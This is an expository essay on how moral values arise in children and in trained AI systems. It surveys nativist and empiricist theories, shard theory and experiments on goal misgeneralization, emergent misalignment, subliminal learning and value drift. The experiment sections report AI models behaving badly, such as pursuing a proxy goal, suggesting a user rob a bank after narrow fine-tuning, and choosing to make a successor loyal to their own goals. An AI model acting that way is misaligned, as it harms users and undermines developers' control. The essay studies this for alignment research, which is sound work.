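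This is a good reply, though its evidence on timing is incomplete. The studies Prinz cites found different styles of discipline among parents of three-year-olds, but children start to make the distinction before that age, so he has to assume that parents treat younger children similarly. The nativist has a larger problem. Chomsky could point to particular kinds of sentence that children seldom hear but still get right. Prinz asks for a comparable moral inference, one that children make without enough instruction, and knows of none.

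The closest thing to a child without a moral education may be Victor, a boy of about 12 who came out of a French forest in 1799 after apparently growing up alone. His teacher, Jean Itard, once punished him for doing his lessons well, to see how he would react. Victor fought back and bit him, and Itard took this as proof of a sense of justice. Prinz points out that Itard had long been punishing the boy for stealing, which could have taught him to tell fair treatment from unfair. Victor's reaction also may not have required a sense of justice, since even a rat may react violently when punishment suddenly replaces an expected reward.

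Prinz accepts that morality depends on innate emotions but denies that any of them evolved for morality. He compares morality to the tricks in a flea circus. Fleas will toss a tiny ball to each other if the trainer coats it with a chemical they dislike. The trick relies on an innate reaction, but nobody would say that fleas have an innate ability to play catch.

### Learning moral rules by statistics

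Nichols, in *Rational rules*, offers the empiricist a more exact account of how children could learn moral distinctions. He mainly answers John Mikhail, whose *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011) defends an innate moral grammar. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, illustrates Nichols's central idea, the size principle, with dice. Suppose a friend has five dice, with 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 sides. She picks one at random and rolls it 12 times, and every roll is below 6. All five dice could have produced these rolls, but for a die with n sides the probability of that exact sequence is

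(1/n)¹²

The six-sided die is therefore about 460 times as likely as the ten-sided one to produce it, and the chance that she picked the six-sided die is about 83%. More generally, when several hypotheses fit the data and one lies inside another, the narrower one is more probable.

Suppose a child hears adults object ten times when someone takes another child's toy. The rule might forbid only taking toys, or it might also forbid standing by while others take them. If adults enforcing the wider rule objected to both equally often, the chance that all ten objections would be about taking is 1 in 1,024. The child can therefore reasonably infer the narrow rule. Nichols thinks this explains why many moral rules apply to what people do and not to what they allow, and why some forbid harm that people intend but not harm they merely foresee. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues note in *Rational Learners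 and Moral Rules* that the size principle also plays a part in learning words.

The strength of the inference depends on how adults choose what to mention. They may notice taking more than standing by. If nine in ten objections would be about taking even under the wider rule, the same ten examples favour the narrow rule by less than three to one. To compare the two rules, the child also has to think of them both. Sterkenburg and Grünwald said that someone has to supply the candidate hypotheses for standard learning methods, and a nativist can ask who supplies the child's. Nichols could answer that children need the difference between doing and allowing in many situations unrelated to morality, so even if it is innate, it need not be part of a moral faculty.

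Mikhail and Nichols also disagree about the origin of the principle that whatever no rule forbids is permitted. Mikhail treats it as part of the innate grammar. Nichols argues that children can learn it from the way adults teach, since a teacher who lists only prohibitions implies that everything else is allowed.

May finds Nichols's account convincing for childhood but incomplete for adults. Many Americans became more accepting of gay people after a relative or friend came out. They noticed, without any authority teaching them a broader rule, that they could not consistently respect a daughter's relationship and condemn others like it. In *Moral Nativism*, Rex and Abrantes (2016) find little evidence for a moral grammar like the one Chomsky proposed for language, but they think people learn some moral rules so easily that the brain must be prepared for them in some way.

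May suggests that AI could test Nichols's theory. If machines failed to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them, that would count against the theory. Today's language models don't provide this test, because they are trained on far more discussion of right and wrong than any child hears.

A machine could know moral rules perfectly and still lack moral values. Prinz describes psychopaths who can talk about morality but, in his view, lack the emotions on which moral judgment depends. A model that predicts text has to learn what both a swindler and an honest person would write next. Found data can therefore teach it a lot about what people consider wrong without determining whether it will act like the swindler or the honest person.

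### What a genome can specify

A creature also needs something that makes it care. Several researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have looked for this in the human brain. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner compares the genome to a programmer who wants a neural network to value trees. The network will form an internal representation of trees as it learns, but the programmer can't predict where, and finding it after training is hard. Similarly, a person's concept of death forms through learning, probably in a place that can't be predicted, so it seems that genes can't simply connect it to fear. Turner concludes that genes can't directly specify many of our values and biases.

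Genes can still specify reactions to signals that exist before any learning, such as pain or a sweet taste. Eibl-Eibesfeldt's squirrels may have needed only the feel of a hard object to start burying, not a concept of nuts. Genes might also connect a reaction to a learned concept indirectly. If an innate circuit responded to a few crude features of snakes, the brain could later strengthen the connection between fear and whichever cells representing learned concepts were active at the same time. Turner's argument is therefore good evidence against a direct connection between genes and learned concepts, but not against every way genes could influence what people value.

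Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory to explain how values could form with only simple innate rewards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward centre, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations involving friends. *Shard Theory*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests that shards may negotiate with each other, which could explain why people sometimes act against their better judgment.

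On the podcast AXRP (2023), the host introduced shard theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Pope thinks evolution is a much worse comparison. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope points out that the animals of one generation together take billions of learning steps, and that almost all of what they learn disappears when they die. Evolution then changes the next generation only slightly. An AI system's weights, by contrast, keep what each training step adds. For questions about values, this makes the genome more like a designer's choices before training than like training itself.

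Shard theory leaves out much of how people acquire values. ErisApprentice (2024) finds in *Shard Theory* that the theory resembles conditioning but does not cover top-down influences, which may make values less dependent on particular situations. Nichols similarly objects to reinforcement-based theories of moral learning because parents usually just tell children the rules. He thinks it would be sadistic to make children discover each rule through rewards and punishments. May thinks this contrast between instruction and reinforcement is too sharp, because children may still learn from experience when a rule has exceptions, such as white lies.

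### A learning part and a steering part

Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives innate structure a larger and more definite role. His series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised January 2026) divides the brain into two systems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and the cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the brain and "learns from scratch". Byrnes applies that term to any memory that starts empty and any machine-learning system that starts with random weights, however complicated its layout. The Steering Subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and is the basis of all human motivation, including concern for other people.

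This division resembles the one between AlphaGo Zero's network and its scoring rule. Byrnes's learning system is blank only in the sense that the network was, and the person as a whole is not blank. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* combines Byrnes's account with its author's proposal that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions, each training a different part of the cortex. If that is right, the brain starts with a detailed set of training signals, even if it starts with few finished concepts.

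### Miller's objection from heritability

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that shard theory gives genes too small a role. Miller (2022), in *The heritability of human values*, bases the objection on behaviour genetics, which studies how genetic differences are related to differences in behaviour. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average about half of the genes that vary between people. A simple estimate of heritability is

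2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

If the correlation for some political attitude were 0.5 in identical twins and 0.3 in fraternal twins, its heritability would be 40%. Such results are hard to explain if genes supply only a few crude rewards that are the same for everyone.

But they don't show that the genome contains a concept of politics. Genes could make one person more fearful and another more sociable, and the two might then form different views through experience. Heritability also concerns only differences between people, so an innate fear of heights that everyone shared equally would have a heritability of zero. Turner could therefore be right that genes cannot specify learned concepts, while Miller is right that genetic differences matter for values.

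Byrnes's account can accommodate both. In a reply to Miller's essay, he argues that the innate reward function changes as people develop, as when the sex drive increases at puberty. Genes can therefore influence values long after birth without specifying any learned concept. The heritability evidence remains a serious objection to any version of shard theory in which everyone starts with the same rewards and only experience makes people differ.

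### Rewards that people write

Unlike the genome, programmers can intervene after a machine has formed its concepts. They can use a trained language model to judge whether an answer is honest, then use that judgment as a reward for another model. They can also change the reward partway through training or write new examples in plain English. Turner's argument therefore limits designers much less than it limits the genome, although finding a particular concept among a network's weights remains hard.

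Shard theory applies best to machines that learn mainly from rewards. Its most useful suggestion is that a learner need not come to value the reward itself. In CHAI's example, the brain rewards a smile, but the person comes to care about the friend. Likewise, a system trained on a reward may come to aim at something that usually accompanied the reward in training. The programmer who wrote the reward would then have influenced the system's values without choosing them.

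The theory fits language models less well. During pre-training, a model learns to predict text in which people already express fully formed values, and it receives no reward like the friend's smile. Training with rewards comes later, when the model can already imitate many kinds of people, and may do more to select among them than to build values from nothing.

Byrnes's account applies most directly to brain-like AI, which nobody has built yet. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a summary of his revised series, reports his view that such an AI would have an explicit reward function, whose design would be critical for alignment. The AI might learn all its concepts from experience, but people would have written the part that corresponds to the hypothalamus and brainstem.

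The heritability studies have no direct counterpart in machines. But AI researchers, unlike behaviour geneticists, can train one model many times from the same starting weights, changing only the reward or only the data, and compare the values each copy ends up with.

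## What experiments show about where a trained model's values come from

Researchers can test whether training data affect a system's values by changing only the data and seeing whether the values change. If values differ between systems trained on the same data, something else also matters, such as the architecture, the training procedure or the starting weights. Comparisons between existing language models are harder to interpret because models from different companies usually differ in both design and training text.

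### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the character starts on the left, has to avoid monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same rewards. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

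In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, with position favouring neither. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so the preference for colour must have come from something other than the data. The researchers attribute such results mostly to the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm. But they used one kind of network and one learning algorithm throughout, so we can't tell from their experiments which of the two was responsible.

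*CoinRun* (2023) tested a different algorithm, ACE, on the same game and reports that the ACE agent turned back for the coin where the standard agent got stuck. ACE also kept learning on the new levels, although it received no rewards there, so the extra data may explain the difference just as well as the algorithm does.

More varied training data also helped. The original agent pursued the coin far more often when just 2% of the training levels placed the coin randomly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. In these cases, the bias affected only what the training data left undetermined.

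A bias can also outweigh some evidence. In another maze, the agent had to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese around within a small area near the corner, the agent kept heading for the corner, and it stopped only when the area became quite large. In a fourth game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, which were scarce. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, though this earned it no extra reward. It had come to pursue keys, which were only a means to the reward, much as shard theory would predict.

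### Bad advice that spreads

Language models can generalize in a similarly unexpected way. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of programming requests answered with code that had security flaws. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong answers about cars, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training on correct answers to the same kinds of question did not produce the effect, so it depended on the content of the answers.

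Yet every example was about cars, so a model that gives bad advice only about cars fits the data as well as one that gives bad advice about everything. As in CoinRun, something other than the data determined how the model generalized.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned four models from three companies on the same data, which contained subtly harmful advice in three fields. The table shows how often each model then gave misaligned answers to general questions.

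| Model | Medical advice | Legal advice | Security advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

After training on good advice in the same fields, none of the four models gave misaligned answers more than 0.5% of the time. The effect therefore doesn't depend on one company's model, though all four are transformers. The differences between models are harder to interpret because they vary in size, design and pre-training text. Each figure also comes from eight questions with about 30 answers each, so gaps of a few points could easily be chance.

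Newer comparisons also cover a narrow range of designs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests eight models but no mixture-of-experts models, in which different parts of the network handle different inputs. The study used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. It excluded mixture-of-experts models because LoRA would change them differently, which would make the results hard to compare.

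Wang and colleagues varied the training procedure. In one set of experiments, they rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for its own wrong answers instead of giving it bad answers to imitate, and misalignment spread again. Versions of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the ordinary version, whereas safety training had made little difference when GPT-4o learned by imitation. The researchers suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers. This is plausible, but the experiments with the two procedures used different models and training signals, so they do not isolate the effect of the procedure.

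### Why the broad change is easier to learn

According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues found general misalignment much easier to reach than misalignment confined to one subject, as measured by efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues then looked for a way to make a model learn the narrow version. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the size of the weight adjustments. They hoped that one schedule would fit the advice equally well without making the model broadly misaligned, but they found no meaningful difference between the schedules. Under all of them, misalignment generally increased as the model fitted the training data more closely.

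This result makes it less likely that the broad change is an artifact of one training schedule. But every schedule used gradient descent with LoRA on the same model, so a very different procedure might still produce the narrow solution.

One explanation is that pre-training has already taught the model to imitate unpleasant characters, and strengthening such a character may be easier than learning a new rule that applies only to cars. Wang and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into simpler parts called features, and found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened a similar feature in Gemma 3, 62% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning.

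These experiments are good evidence that the models could already behave badly before fine-tuning. They also suggest that the characters came from pre-training text, since the web pages that activated the features most strongly included stories about villains and domination. However, when Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on those human-written pages, the models did not reliably become misaligned. Fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers based on the same pages did misalign them, so the form of the data matters as well as its content.

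Training on human writing can also cause misalignment. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from an internet forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most popular answers caused some. Popular chemistry answers are unlikely to teach malice, but the researchers discuss the possibility that further training of any kind can partly erase earlier safety training and let behaviour from pre-training return.

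Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that the model adopts a new character. They averaged the original model's internal activity across the training questions, then measured how far its activity on each of 822 other questions was from that average. After fine-tuning, the model gave more malicious answers to questions closer to the average. The mean correlation between distance and malice was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. If the model had simply switched to an evil character, distance should have mattered much less.

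Li and colleagues also rewrote advice as computer code, and code as advice, without changing the meaning, which reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. They found that different datasets changed a model's internal activity in different directions, especially when one dataset was advice and the other code. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that directions taken from the Gemma and Qwen model families could reduce misalignment in other families, but those from Llama were much less useful.

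An experiment with an artificial language shows that behaviour can spread even when the training data contains no villains. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer from random weights on sequences of invented ideas. Each task had two acceptable kinds of answer, such as the last idea in the sequence or the first. The researchers first trained the model to prefer one kind everywhere, which they labelled "aligned". They then trained it to give the other kind for one task in one domain, the artificial equivalent of a subject such as medicine.

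The change spread to other domains and tasks, although neither kind of answer was inherently better. It spread further across domains than across tasks, and further from tasks the model had learned well. In ordinary language, a model trained to tutor badly in medicine was also more likely to tutor badly in finance than to summarize medical texts badly. These results suggest that emergent misalignment is partly ordinary generalization, though an evil character learned in pre-training could still strengthen the misalignment.

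Askin and colleagues also varied the pre-training data in the artificial language. When the data contained more "misaligned" answers, the effects of later fine-tuning on a difficult task spread more widely. The same fine-tuning data can therefore teach different things to models pre-trained on different data. Because they tested only transformers on this language, their experiment can't separate the effect of the data from any bias transformers have toward spreading a change in this way.

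### Preferences hidden in numbers

Training data can pass on a preference without containing anything a reader would connect with it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, which they called subliminal learning, by training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example in which researchers tell the teacher that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue a list of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers may also come to name cats as its favourite animal.

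Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation depends on the two models starting with the same weights. A simplified example shows why. Suppose each model has only two weights, and its output for a given list of numbers is the first weight plus twice the second. Acquiring a love of cats changes the teacher's weights by (3, 1), which raises this output by 3 + 2 = 5. The student still has the original weights and trains to match the teacher's output. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error, 5, multiplied by that weight's influence on the output, which is 1 for the first weight and 2 for the second. With a step size of 0.1, the student's weights change by (0.5, 1).

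To check whether this brings the student closer to the teacher, we multiply the two changes weight by weight and add the results:

0.5 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 2.5

The total is positive, so the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction. In this simple model, the total always equals the step size times the square of the error, so it can never be negative. Imitating the teacher on a list of numbers unrelated to cats still moves the student toward the weights that produce the preference. In a real network, the argument holds only for small changes. It also fails if the student starts with different weights, because the same change could then have quite different effects.

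Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this more thoroughly with small models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo, varying the starting weights and the order of the pre-training data separately. They had to retrain two models because the published versions that were supposed to have different starting weights did not.

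The table shows how often a student became more likely to name its teacher's favourite animal than every comparison student whose teacher had no such preference. The last column gives the median increase in that probability in the runs where this happened.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
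| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting model is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger. Within Pythia, sharing the random starting weights helped more than sharing the order of the data. Chance set those weights, rather than data or a deliberate choice by the designers, so chance also helps determine which preferences a model picks up. In OLMo, however, models that shared only their pre-training text had a slightly larger median increase than models that shared only their starting weights.

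The training procedure also affects how much the shared starting point matters. In a second method, the student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word. Here Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students that started as copies of the teacher. Part of the transfer is easier to explain with this method, because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names. When the researchers excluded those names from training, the transfer fell sharply but did not always disappear.

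Some researchers have attributed subliminal learning to LoRA. Tang and colleagues also produced it without LoRA, by training all of a model's weights with plain gradient descent, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. Their experiments tested preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in very small models. In the strongest Pythia cases, the students became worse at predicting text.

Askin and colleagues used a misaligned teacher model to train a student and varied the training data. The data affected how much misalignment the student acquired, but the teacher determined the subjects and tasks in which that misalignment was strongest. A company that inspects only the training text could therefore miss what its model will learn. The student still acquired the misalignment through training, and the teacher had acquired it from training or instructions that people designed.

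### Text about how AI systems behave

Pre-training text contains many descriptions of AI systems, from science fiction to safety research. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns to behave like the AI systems described in its training text. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus an extra 1% of synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

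The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions. In one question, it could make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Pre-training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
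|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The improvement in the last row was almost as large in new situations, so the model had not just memorized the right answers. The improvement also remained after all four models went through the same further training on instructions and preferences. When then prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

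The documents about bad behaviour had a less predictable effect. They made no difference in situations they did not cover, and after the further training, the model exposed to them did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in later training.

This is strong evidence that data influence values, because the researchers built all four models in the same way and changed only the text. But the test used multiple-choice questions, and a model might choose differently when it can act. Tice and colleagues also used a single architecture, so we can't tell from their results how much of the ordinary model's 45% came from a built-in bias, or whether another kind of network would respond similarly to the documents.

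The timing of the text also matters. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of pre-training gave most of the benefit. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related experiment in which researchers trained a Llama model on documents about compassion after its main pre-training. They note that material a model learns last may have an unusually strong effect, but that mixing it in from the beginning might work even better.

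### When values appear

After pre-training, companies usually train a language model in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns to favour answers that people or other models rated higher. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed Llama and Qwen models through both stages. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the answers supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral.

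Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly. Training a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and answers, instead raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 15 points. The shifts matched the data, since about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. People assembled both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and probably didn't intend to teach views on immigration.

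Bhatia and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference training hardly changes these positions, but that seems too strong given some of their own results. With one method, support for action on climate change rose by 27 points, more than the change on immigration that they attribute to Alpaca. They explain that the changes are generally smaller because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets usually express similar values and differ mainly in style.

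To test this explanation, the researchers wrote a new dataset in which the preferred answer always supported a position and the rejected one opposed it, then trained the same Llama model on it with each of three methods. On immigration, DPO raised support by 53 points, SIMPO raised it by 15 and PPO did not change it. PPO includes a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour, and reducing that penalty allowed larger changes. Since the starting model and preference data were the same, the differences came from the training method and its settings.

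A newer study compares procedures and models together. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They trained Llama, Qwen and OLMo base models on 11 mixtures, in which anywhere from none to all of the examples sided with the first group. They measured agreement as

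n₁ ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model sided with each group. If 70% of the examples took the Democratic side and the model did so on 90% of the questions, it would have amplified the imbalance by 20 points.

When the models answered directly, they all amplified the imbalance on questions that the training had covered. When they reasoned first, this amplification mostly disappeared. The sequence of training methods mattered more than the choice of base model. Amplification was weakest when training ended with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers to a question. If the model already gives nearly the same answer every time, the rewards hardly differ and it learns little from them.

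The training method also affected whether new data could undo an old preference. Liu and colleagues trained Llama models to strongly prefer one political party, then trained them again on different mixtures of examples from the two sides. A second round of supervised fine-tuning made the models neutral when the new examples were roughly balanced. DPO required a clear majority of examples from the other side, and some training sequences that included GRPO could not make a strongly partisan model neutral with any mixture tested.

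Two models with the same final preference could also differ in how easily it could be changed. Among models that ended up favouring Republicans, an intervention called Override changed 2% of the answers if the first stage of training had also favoured Republicans, but 10% if the first stage had left the model neutral. A model's current behaviour therefore doesn't fully show what it has learned in training.

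Some leanings go back to pre-training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compares small OLMo, Qwen and Llama models before and after their later training. That training slightly changed the strength of various stereotypes but left their relative order the same. The study did not vary the pre-training text and the network design separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the original order.

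### Written principles

A company can also write down the values it wants a model to have. Anthropic has published a constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave and what they should care about. The principles in such a document can enter training as data, if the model learns to predict text that explains them or to imitate answers that follow them. They can also become part of the reward, if another model uses them to decide which answers to reward.

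*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews recent experiments with the first approach. In one, researchers trained a model on synthetic documents about a constitution, and it then behaved better as an agent in tests that the documents had not covered. Such tests are more informative than questions about what the model believes. The improvement could survive later reinforcement learning. In another experiment, training on documents about a model specification, a company's written description of intended behaviour, changed how the model generalized from later examples.

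Examples often fit several principles, just as the rewards in CoinRun fitted two goals. A model that has read why it should refuse a certain request may be better at telling which other requests to refuse. How it generalizes then depends partly on the written explanation and less on its inductive biases.

The method is not fully reliable. The same review reports that evidence is mixed on whether the effects last through different kinds of later training, and that models may learn imperfectly from documents containing negations. That could matter for a constitution, since many principles are prohibitions. The review mentions no experiment that trained different architectures on the same documents, so the results it describes can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the model's biases. Training otherwise identical models on two constitutions with opposite advice would at least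 separate the effect of the principles' content from the effect of extra training.

### The same preferences in different models

If a model's values came only from preference data, two models trained on the same preferences should end up with the same values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. Developers normally make a reward model by training an existing language model on people's choices between answers.

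In one experiment, ten reward models scored every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love". Those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom". Two of the models had the same developer and the same preference data, but one scored forms of "Love" highest and the other scored forms of "Freedom" highest.

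Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama, with identical data and settings. The difference persisted and was surprisingly hard to remove with more preference data. They also found it in the original language models, before any preference training. To compare these, they gave each word the score

½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

where p is the probability that Gemma gives the word and q is the probability that Llama gives it. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 10% and Llama 60%, the score is about 0.63. A word with probabilities of 0.0001% and 0.01% scores only about 0.0002, although Llama is 100 times as likely to use it, because neither model would often choose it. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

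The preference data therefore did not determine the reward models' values alone. The leaning toward love or freedom was already present before preference training. But Llama and Gemma differ in both design and pre-training text, so the difference in their leanings could have come entirely from the text. Liu and colleagues' comparison has the same limitation, since their three base models also had different pre-training.

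Researchers have compared architectures trained on identical text, but to study how they predict language rather than what values they learn. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) trained 18 small models, six each of transformers, Mamba and RWKV, on the same passages in the same order. Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using a transformer's attention. The six models of each architecture used different random seeds, which helped separate the effects of design from chance. A similar experiment on values would need models large enough to give meaningful answers to questions about values.

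Suitable models may already exist. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) examines three NVIDIA models with about 8 billion weights each. One is a transformer, one uses Mamba-2 and the third combines the two. NVIDIA reports that all three were trained on the same data with the same settings. Researchers could ask each model the questions about love and freedom, then fine-tune all three on the same bad advice and measure how far the effect spreads. The transformer and the hybrid also differ in several other design choices, so a difference in their answers would be evidence about the design as a whole rather than attention in particular.
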